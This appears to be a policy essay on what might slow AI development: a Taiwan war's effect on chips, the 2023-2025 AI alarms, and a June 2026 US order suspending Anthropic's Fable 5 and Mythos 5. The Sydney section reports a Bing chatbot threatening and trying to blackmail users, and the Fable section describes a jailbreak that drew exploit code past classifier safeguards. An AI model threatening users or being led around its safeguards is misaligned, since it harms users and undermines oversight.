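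Replacing Taiwan's plants would take years. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chief executive, C.C. Wei, estimated that developing a new process, building the plants and reaching full production would take five to seven years. A competitor that already has a similar process could move faster. The shortest outside estimate of the recovery is about 20 months, for other manufacturers to catch up with TSMC. The longest is about 15 years, during which the world would make only as many microprocessors as it did in the early 2000s. That estimate dates from 2022, before the Arizona plant opened, and now looks too pessimistic.

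An invasion of Taiwan could cost the world economy up to $10 trillion in the first year, according to a Bloomberg estimate reported in Invezz's *A $10-trillion reckoning* (2026). China would suffer too, because nearly $1.3 trillion of its trade passes through the Taiwan Strait, including 58% of its imports by sea. Those figures come from a think tank study described in IANS's *China to face huge economic costs if Taiwan Strait is blocked* (2026). These losses give Beijing good reason not to attack, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) reports that many analysts still put the chance of an invasion within a decade above 10%.

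### Who would keep computing power

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that an invasion of Taiwan would damage Western AI much more than Chinese AI, because the West would lose its supply of new chips. China has less to lose, since American export controls already limit which chips it can buy, and Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power.

That argument is about new chips, and the existing ones would still work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rent abroad. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, which was roughly a quarter of the total. That implies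 about 14 million H100-equivalents for the five American companies together and about 1 million for Chinese companies.

If the United States got no new chips while China doubled its stock every year, China would still need almost four years to catch up with those five companies. If its stock doubled every two years, it would need almost eight. Any production in Arizona would lengthen that time, and smuggled chips would shorten it. The American lead in computing power would probably survive the first few years of a war, even though American companies would lose more of their expected growth than Chinese companies would.

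Losing that growth would be a severe change for them. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, reaching about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. It used about half of this for research and training and the rest to serve customers. If the supply of new chips stopped, OpenAI could double its research computing by turning its customers away, equal to about six months of growth at its recent pace. If the US government gave one developer all the chips of the five big owners, that developer would have about eight times as much computing power as OpenAI had, equal to a year and a half of growth. Each step would work only once, but a chip shortage would still give Washington a strong reason to merge AI companies. A later section discusses such mergers as a response to a misuse disaster.

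*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, an amateur simulation, includes such a merger. It multiplies the leading American company's computing power by 2.5 after an invasion and makes research speed proportional to the square root of computing power, so fourteen times as many chips would make research only about four times as fast. The United States stays ahead in the simulation unless China also steals a leading model, in which case the American lead can shrink to three months. The exact numbers mean little, but any lead that rests on chips is vulnerable to theft, because a stolen model gives the thief the results of years of computing, much as stolen bomb designs helped the Soviet Union.

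The result would also depend on how the conflict went. These are rough judgments about four possibilities:

| Conflict | Supply of chips | Likely effect on AI |
|---|---|---|
| A blockade that ends within months | Taiwan's plants survive and resume shipping | A short delay, with the US still ahead |
| A war that ruins Taiwan's plants | Arizona and China each make some new chips | A slower race, with the US ahead for several years |
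| A war that also damages American and Chinese plants | Almost none beyond existing stocks | Close to a halt in the growth of computing power |
| A settlement that gives China access to Taiwan's output | Large, but shared differently | A fast race with a smaller US lead |

The second outcome seems more likely than the third, because attacking factories on the American or Chinese mainland would risk nuclear war. Even the third would not stop AI progress completely. Researchers could still find better algorithms with the chips they had, though they would have less computing power to test new ideas.

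AI could help cause such a war. Lawfare argues that rapid progress in American labs, combined with export controls, could give Beijing a reason to disrupt the chip supply. But China's claim to Taiwan is far older than the AI race, so a war could also start for reasons unrelated to AI, before either government had decided how much AI matters.

### What the 2026 Iran war did

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. QatarEnergy stopped producing liquefied natural gas after a drone attack on its huge Ras Laffan plant. In late June, Qatar's prime minister was still promising normal production "within a few weeks" (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Qatar Says to Resume Normal LNG Production 'Within a Few Weeks'*, 2026).

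Qatar's gas fields also supply much of the world's helium, which chipmakers use to control heat. The war caused helium shortages that disrupted companies around the world, including in China. Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Temporarily Bans Helium Exports as US-Iran Tensions Flare Again* (2026) reported that Beijing temporarily banned helium exports when fighting resumed in July. A government can respond to a shortage by keeping its own supply at home, which makes the shortage worse for everyone else.

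TSMC got through the year almost unharmed. In April its chief financial officer said the company had several helium suppliers, a reserve stock and enough energy, according to AFP (2026). But it expected some chemicals and gases to become more expensive, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC ups revenue guidance and capex buoyed by multiyear AI megatrend* (2026). In July it raised its planned investment for the year from at most $56 billion to between $60 billion and $64 billion. Strong demand for AI then brought it a record quarterly profit, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026).

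The war had a clearer effect on data centers in the Gulf. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) attributes the attacks partly to Washington's decision to use the centers for military work as well. The United Arab Emirates had planned a single AI campus in Abu Dhabi covering 26 square kilometers and drawing 5 gigawatts of power, one of the largest projects outside the United States. Cornwell, Ayyub and Azhari (2026), in *Exclusive-UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, reported that officials would probably spread it across the country instead and were considering air defenses and underground buildings.

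*UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026), an article in an Emirati newspaper, reported that experts at a forum in June expected the big technology companies to stay in the region. Scattered and fortified sites will probably cost more and take longer to build, but they still add computing power.

The Iran war is weak evidence about the effects of a war over Taiwan. It interrupted supplies that chipmakers had stockpiled or could buy elsewhere, and it threatened data centers in a region with a small share of the world's AI chips. A war over Taiwan would hit the chip factories themselves, and there are no spare factories to replace them.

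### Slower progress or an emergency program

Some people expect a war over Taiwan to speed up AI development, as the Second World War sped up work on the atomic bomb. Armed forces would want AI for planning, drones and cyberattacks, and legislatures approve spending in wartime that they would refuse in peacetime. The prediction market *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* is about whether this boost would outweigh the damage to the chip supply. One commenter there thought the war would be too short for military research to make up for the lost chips.

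The length of the war may matter less than how long the factories take to replace. Groves could build his plants in under three years because American firms made most of what the plants needed. An advanced chip plant needs lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can make, and engineers whose experience is mostly in Taiwan. Emergency money would help finish the Arizona plants sooner, but it could not replace Taiwan's chip production within a year or two. A war that destroyed Taiwan's plants would therefore be more likely to slow AI development than to speed it up for at least the first few years.

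If a war slowed AI progress, the slowdown would not necessarily make AI safer. A negotiated pause would leave companies with their chips and let them share safety findings with foreign rivals. In a war, governments would treat those findings as military secrets and might deploy unreliable systems because the enemy could do the same. Outside testers could lose access to the most capable models. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI as high under a US national project, so a slowdown of this kind would do little to reassure them.

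The extra years could still be useful if safety researchers got enough computing power to study existing systems, but they would be competing with the military for scarce chips. Officials might not slow down even if they learned that the enemy was far behind, since the United States continued the Manhattan Project after learning this about Germany.

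## The AI alarms of 2023 to 2025

The AI alarms of 2023 to 2025 were much milder than a reactor meltdown or a war. A chatbot's hostile messages set off the first, researchers and executives raised others in public statements, and a Chinese company caused the last by releasing a good model. Nobody died in any of these events, so they could affect AI development only by changing people's minds.

### Sydney

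In early February 2023, Microsoft let a small group of people try a new chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Some of them drew out a hostile persona called Sydney. It told a German student that he was a potential threat to its "integrity and confidentiality", and it threatened to blackmail a philosophy professor before deleting the messages, according to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter*. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, told the magazine that Sydney was "a warning shot".

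Other people who worried about AI were less sure. In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, Karnofsky guessed that the chatbot was acting out a kind of story it had seen before, rather than pursuing goals of its own, and that better training might easily fix it, but was disturbed that nobody had clearly explained the behavior. In the forum post *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, the researcher Evan Hubinger raised the more worrying possibility that Bing ran on a newer, larger model than ChatGPT and that such failures might be harder to remove from larger models.

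Hubinger was right about the new model. In March, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been using OpenAI's GPT-4 for five weeks (Fortune, 2023). But ChatGPT also began offering GPT-4 that month and behaved far better, so poor training is a more likely explanation for Bing's behavior than the model's size.

One petition called for taking the chatbot offline. Some people who feared advanced AI opposed the petition, arguing that a false alarm would make the public ignore a real one, and at least one signer withdrew. The episode fits the argument in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that a warning shot is a conclusion people draw rather than something they observe.

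Microsoft kept the chatbot running but limited conversations to 5 exchanges per session and 50 a day, because long chats could confuse the model, as Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explains. By mid-March the limits were 15 and 150, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Lets Everyone Try its New Bing Chatbot*. In May, Microsoft removed the waiting list and announced that users had held over half a billion chats in 90 days. Microsoft responded in under two weeks, but the response changed only one product's settings and did not slow the training of any model.

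### The six-month pause

The next alarm was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated March 22. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and use the time to write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. If the labs did not stop quickly, it called on governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

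The signers were not asking companies to stop selling existing models or to stop AI research in general. A company could therefore release a chatbot and raise a billion dollars without doing anything they had asked it not to do. During the six months they named, the leading companies did the following:

- Training: in May, Google (2023) announced that its next model, Gemini, was still in training. Epoch AI estimates that the largest version took about 5.0 × 10²⁵ calculations, compared with 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.
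- Releases: Google released PaLM 2 in May, Anthropic released Claude 2 and Meta released Llama 2 in July, and OpenAI began selling a business version of ChatGPT in August.
- Money: Anthropic raised $450 million in May, and a newer company, Inflection, raised $1.3 billion in June. Three days after the six months ended, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, as reported by Confino (2023), in *What is Anthropic?*.

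Gemini is the clearest breach of the proposed pause, since Google was probably training a more powerful model than GPT-4 during that period. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July 2023, less than four months after signing the letter that called for the pause.

In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). OpenAI may therefore have come close to meeting the main demand of the letter's signers without changing its plans. If Altman had publicly agreed to pause, the letter would have looked like a partial success, even though OpenAI's work might have continued at the same speed.

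Anthony Aguirre, who organized the letter, acknowledged a year later in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had not paused: "If anything they have sped up." Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* (2023) had already compared the supposed pause to a starting gun. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that critics also accused the signers of exaggerating what the models could do. If investors believed the exaggeration, the letter could have attracted money to AI, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord had feared publicity might. But investors had been excited about AI since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and there is little sign that they needed the letter to persuade them.

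One company, Anthropic, did promise in a policy published in September 2023 to pause, holding back more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. Aguirre objected to this general approach, comparing it to braking when a car's front wheels are already over a cliff.

### Public support without a pause

The public favored a pause much more than the companies did. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 69% supported it. The question mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one, which probably encouraged people to agree. Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) reported 51% support in a survey of 2,444 adults that mentioned only "some" technology leaders.

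Support was also lower when the question involved compulsion. AI Impacts lists a poll in which 49% favored a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research and 25% opposed it. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favors caution, commissioned that poll and another in August 2023, in which 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up (Benton Institute, 2023). The percentages depend on the wording, but supporters of a slowdown outnumbered opponents in all of these polls.

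Americans who expressed this support had no direct way to stop a training run. Swedes voted on nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Italians did after Chernobyl, but Americans had no such vote on AI, and no federal agency had clear authority to block the training of a model. The polls also do not show how many people would have changed their vote over AI or accepted slower growth, because people give up nothing by agreeing with a pollster.

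Italy's data protection regulator did force ChatGPT offline in the country from the end of March until late April 2023. The regulator was concerned about privacy rather than the dangers in the letter, but it could act within days because it already had the power to enforce privacy law.

### The extinction statement and Bletchley

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Bengio, fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement was a graver warning than the pause letter but contained no specific demand, so executives who would not pause could sign it without making a specific commitment.

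Governments then acted fairly quickly. In July, seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Aguirre told Axios that these were "not nearly up to the task." In October, President Joe Biden signed an order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government.

On November 1 and 2, Britain hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, partly in response to the earlier alarms. The summit also raised an alarm itself when 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. They promised to cooperate on the risks but did not agree to limit development.

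Before the Bletchley summit, Aguirre had called the British process the best bet for "slowing down" AI, while Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, had told a conference that a summit could "create an institutional framework" for AI safety. Governments did create the framework Dowden hoped for. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute that November, the United States created its own within a federal standards agency, and in May 2024 several governments agreed to link such institutes in an international network. The institutes studied and tested models but had no power to keep a model off the market.

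President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Both institutes remained, but with new names and priorities. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

### California's two bills

Legislation took longer. When the pause letter's six months ran out, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a signer, complained in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) that no new laws had passed. In February 2024, the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4 took only about a fifth of that many calculations, so the bill would have exempted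 the model that the letter's signers had treated as the limit.

Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Legislators weakened it in August, partly by dropping a proposed new state agency, and then passed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous.

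Exactly one year later, Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Required | Required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
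| Maximum fine | At least 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest rules cover only companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Newsom's objection to focusing on the largest models therefore does not explain why he vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53. The more important difference is that SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose what they are doing, while SB 1047 could also have forced them to hold back a model.

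SB 53 took effect in January 2026, almost three years after the pause letter. The largest developers were already publishing safety plans, so the law mostly made a voluntary practice compulsory for them.

### DeepSeek's R1

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests, and anyone could download it for free. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of R1's base model cost about $5.6 million, excluding salaries and earlier experiments.

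Investors took this to mean that AI companies would need fewer chips. On January 27, Nvidia lost 17% of its market value, or almost $600 billion, the largest one-day loss by any company up to then. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957, and Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry. They feared falling behind China, so they usually called for faster American development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for tighter controls on chip exports to slow China down.

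Spending on AI rose sharply in 2025, but companies had settled many of their plans before the market fell:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 3 | Microsoft says it will spend about $80 billion on AI data centers in its financial year |
| January 21 | OpenAI and its partners announce Stargate, a data center project of up to $500 billion |
| January 24 | Meta plans to invest $60 billion to $65 billion |
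| January 27 | Nvidia's shares fall 17% |
| February 4 | Google's parent company plans to invest about $75 billion |
| February 6 | Amazon plans to invest about $100 billion |

The February plans might have been just as large without R1, since both companies were already short of computing power for their customers. But the big companies did not make the spending cuts that investors had feared R1 would cause. Nvidia recovered and in July became the first company worth $4 trillion.

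The effect on policy is similarly unclear. Trump revoked Biden's order on the day DeepSeek released R1 and signed a new one to remove barriers to American AI on January 23, before the market fell. In April, the administration restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, but in July it agreed to allow them again. DeepSeek was probably not the administration's main concern, since it reversed the restriction so quickly.

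R1 had a clearer effect on how widely companies shared AI. DeepSeek published its training method along with the model, so other developers could copy both. Altman conceded soon afterward that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, and in August the company released its first open language models since 2019. Altman also promised to bring some releases forward, although o3-mini, which followed within days, had already been due around then. R1 probably sped up AI development, but more by helping smaller developers catch up than by pushing the leaders ahead, so it made AI less concentrated.

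### No control group

Political action quickly followed the 2023 warnings, but the warnings may not have caused it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lists the pause letter, the extinction statement, Biden's executive order, the Bletchley summit and the safety institutes, and concludes that expert warnings "triggered rapid political action." Aguirre co-wrote the paper, so he is helping to judge the effect of a letter he organized. The paper's evidence is mainly that the action came after the warnings. ChatGPT came before both, and its sudden popularity could have prompted experts to speak out and governments to regulate. Aguirre also lists the European Union's AI Act among the developments since the letter, but it was proposed in 2021, before the letter was written.

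The case that the warnings had an effect is strongest for the AI safety institutes. No government had one before 2023, and Britain and the United States announced theirs around the time of a summit on the dangers the experts had described. The warnings probably helped to create the institutes, or at least to create them sooner.

Any effect on the speed of AI development is much harder to establish. Csereklyei could compare reactor construction in 31 countries, some of which responded much more strongly to Chernobyl than others. The AI alarms reached every leading developer at about the same time, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with. Epoch AI found that AI capabilities improved almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the previous two years, but they might have improved even faster without the alarms.

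It is easier to put an upper bound on any slowdown. Google trained Gemini in 2023, so the industry as a whole did not pause that year. The measures governments adopted mostly required staff time for tests and reports, and took little computing power away from research. These measures could still have delayed a few models by days or weeks without anyone outside the companies noticing.

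## The June 2026 order that shut down two Anthropic models

In June 2026, a US Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models within hours. The department issued the order over a flaw in one model's safeguards, although there was no report that anyone had used the flaw to do harm. The order stayed in force for 18 days. It effectively took a leading AI model off the market, which none of the alarms of 2023 to 2025 had led the US government to do.

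### One model in two versions

Anthropic released its first Mythos model in April 2026, but only to selected organizations. Mythos could find unknown vulnerabilities in software and combine them into working attacks without human help. Fortune reported that Anthropic first gave it to 12 American technology and financial companies so they could repair their own systems, then to about 40 more (Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*). Foreign governments and companies soon wanted it too.

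Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 followed on June 9. They were the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic again restricted it to trusted partners. Fable 5 was available to everyone and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set these classifiers to block many harmless requests as well, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous.

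### From a phone call to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable and found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. Then, on June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models.

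At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Accounts conflict about what happened next. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and would not describe the threat. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

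The order came that afternoon at 5:21, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | Trump issues an executive order on voluntary government testing of new models |
| June 9 | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 11 | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak |
| June 12 | Commerce bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disables them for everyone |
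| June 26 | Commerce frees Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions and for Anthropic's foreign staff |
| June 30 | Commerce withdraws the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide |

Mythos 5 therefore began to return five days before Fable 5, though never to the general public. On June 30 Anthropic was still working with the government to restore other partners' access, including those abroad, even though the company no longer needed a license to do so.

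### An order about foreigners

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement covered people in every other country, foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Americans could still legally use both models, but the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities. Violations could bring criminal penalties, so the company ended access for everyone.

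Even a customer with a US address could have caused a violation. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that business software often sends requests to a model automatically, so an American company's systems might have passed the answers to employees who were foreign nationals.

The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it needs a license for certain exports, without having to publish a rule first. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*. Under American law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's home country,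 which is known as a "deemed export."

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Lutnick cited. One is a section of a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, which is an odd basis for an order that also covered Canadians and Britons.

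More fundamentally, using a model over the internet may not be an export at all. The user sees the model's answers but never its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote use, which would have been unnecessary if they already covered it.

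Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible reply from the government, that access alone may give away some of the technology because a foreign laboratory can ask the model huge numbers of questions and train its own system on the answers. But the deemed-export rule exempts finished programs, even though engineers can, with difficulty, work backward from them to the source code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government, arguing that some of a model's answers could be controlled technology if they would help someone build a cyberweapon. That might justify blocking those answers, but to justify blocking all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block such answers.

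A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, and the government withdrew the controls a week later. The weak legal case for the order did little to delay its effect, because Anthropic complied in under five hours and no company would risk prosecution while waiting for a judge to rule.

### How serious was the flaw?

On the night of the order, Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company called the vulnerabilities minor and already known, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them. It later tested several weaker models on the one case in which Fable had written attack code. All of them, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

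Anthropic had an interest in that result, but independent experts broadly agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

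The models' capabilities were a better argument for the order than the jailbreak itself. A government official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because none had reached the level of Mythos. A gap in safeguards matters more when the model is more dangerous, so it could be reasonable to tolerate a jailbreak in GPT-5.5 and not in Fable. But Amazon's technique had not unlocked the abilities that set Mythos apart. It showed only that the safeguards could fail in some cases, which Anthropic had acknowledged at launch. No developer knows how to make a model that nobody can jailbreak, so a government that demanded one would have to keep every leading model off the market.

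Officials also worried about who was using Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them foreign, and Anthropic later added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company's access when the government asked. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

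Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). The two explanations are compatible. Security officials probably already wanted controls, and Jassy's call gave them an opportunity to impose them. The administration was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over the Pentagon's use of its models, so it is harder to know whether it would have issued the same order over the same flaw in another company's model.

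### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

This repair addressed one jailbreak technique but did not solve the general problem. Anthropic's promises about future models may matter more. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and later models. Anthropic also offered government testers earlier access to its most advanced models, with computing power and staff to help them.

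Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, since much weaker models could do the same thing. In June there was no agreed scale, so officials and Anthropic could reach opposite conclusions from the same report about whether it was an emergency.

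Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. In his June 2 executive order, Trump had asked companies to share new models with the government before release, but explicitly made this voluntary. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow that procedure, a threat that leaves them little real choice.

A few days before the order, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model that posed unacceptable risks. He wanted outside experts to assess the model first, and he wanted protections against political favoritism, but the June order came with neither.

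### Deployment stopped, but training probably did not

The order restricted who could use two finished models. It did not forbid Anthropic to train new ones, and there is no sign that the company stopped. Anthropic released another model, Claude Sonnet 5, on the day the controls ended. *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that Sonnet 5 was much less capable than Mythos 5 at hacking. Improved versions of Fable and Mythos followed on September 1, according to *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026). These release dates don't rule out a delay of a few days or weeks, but they make a long interruption unlikely.

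The ban on foreign employees could still have slowed research, because many of Anthropic's researchers could not legally use Mythos 5 for two weeks. If the model had been speeding up their work, they lost that benefit, though they could use Opus 4.8 instead. Rozenshtein notes that the ban might even have excluded some of the people needed to repair the safeguards. A rule like this would do far more damage over a year or more, since American AI companies depend heavily on foreign researchers.

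The slowdown in deployment spread beyond Anthropic. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI called this a short-term step and expected a wider release within weeks. It may have agreed because of what had just happened to Anthropic, or because the June 2 executive order already called for something similar.

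### One company held back

OpenAI, Google and SpaceX could keep selling their existing models while Anthropic could not sell its best one. Fable 5 had briefly been the most powerful AI model widely available to consumers, so the order reduced Anthropic's lead and made the market slightly less concentrated. California's action against Cruise similarly removed one robotaxi company while Waymo kept operating.

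Anthropic suffered much less than Cruise did. It could keep selling its older models, and it had recently raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Eighteen days was too short for many customers to rebuild their software around a competitor's model. Anthropic might have lost its market position in a year-long suspension, especially since it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Meanwhile, decisions about the technology became more concentrated. For several days Lutnick decided which organizations could use Mythos 5, and he could change the list at any time. European officials complained that they now depended on Washington for access to the model. CEPA, a Washington policy institute, argued that Chinese competitors gained ground. The number of companies at the frontier stayed the same, but they had more reason to ask the US government for permission, a change that a count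 of companies would not show. Debates about nationalizing AI often begin with this kind of government control without ownership.

The government could act within about a day of Jassy's call because it already had a legal power it was willing to interpret broadly, and because one company could switch the models off centrally. It also had reasons to lift the order quickly, since a long ban would have hurt an industry that the administration wanted to lead the world, and there were no victims demanding that the ban continue. After a real cyberattack, victims would make it much harder for officials to lift an order on the basis of a new classifier and a set of promises.

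## Would a misuse disaster lead to a single national AI project?

The US government forced two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 over a flaw that had caused no reported harm. It would face far more pressure to act after an attack with thousands of victims, for example if a small group used an AI model to make a virus more contagious and the outbreak killed 50,000 people, or if hackers used one to shut down hospitals and power stations across several states.

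For either attack to lead to a single national AI project, investigators would first have to trace it to AI, and the public or the government would have to demand control of the technology. Officials would need the legal power to take over the leading companies, and would have to use it. They would then have to merge the companies' laboratories and keep rivals from catching up. If each of these six steps had an 80% chance of following from the one before, all six would happen only about a quarter of the time. The 80% figure is just an illustration. A government could also start a national project for another reason, such as alarm over a Chinese breakthrough.

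### Two forecasts

In "IV. The Project", part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at nearly everything. He thought a frightening demonstration would help bring this about, perhaps AI helping novices make bioweapons or hacking critical systems on its own. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, and Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power.

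Aschenbrenner argued that private companies could not keep out Chinese spies and that no CEO should command what might become the most powerful weapon in the world. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes a similar argument about spying and notes that a commission advising Congress on China has recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI".

He based his forecast of how quickly Washington might act on the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials dismissed the danger until early March 2020, and within weeks Congress had approved spending worth more than 10% of the economy. But the example supports only his forecast of a fast response, not of a single project, because the government paid several competing companies to develop Covid vaccines and never merged them.

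The main rival forecast is "soft nationalization", in which the state adds one control after another but leaves the companies separate and privately owned. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that the government will first demand information about models and computing clusters, then require its approval for some training runs and releases. Later, it will bring selected models into classified work and direct chips and power to them. The article treats an outright takeover as a serious option only if these measures fail or a crisis occurs, such as a catastrophic cyber or biological incident.

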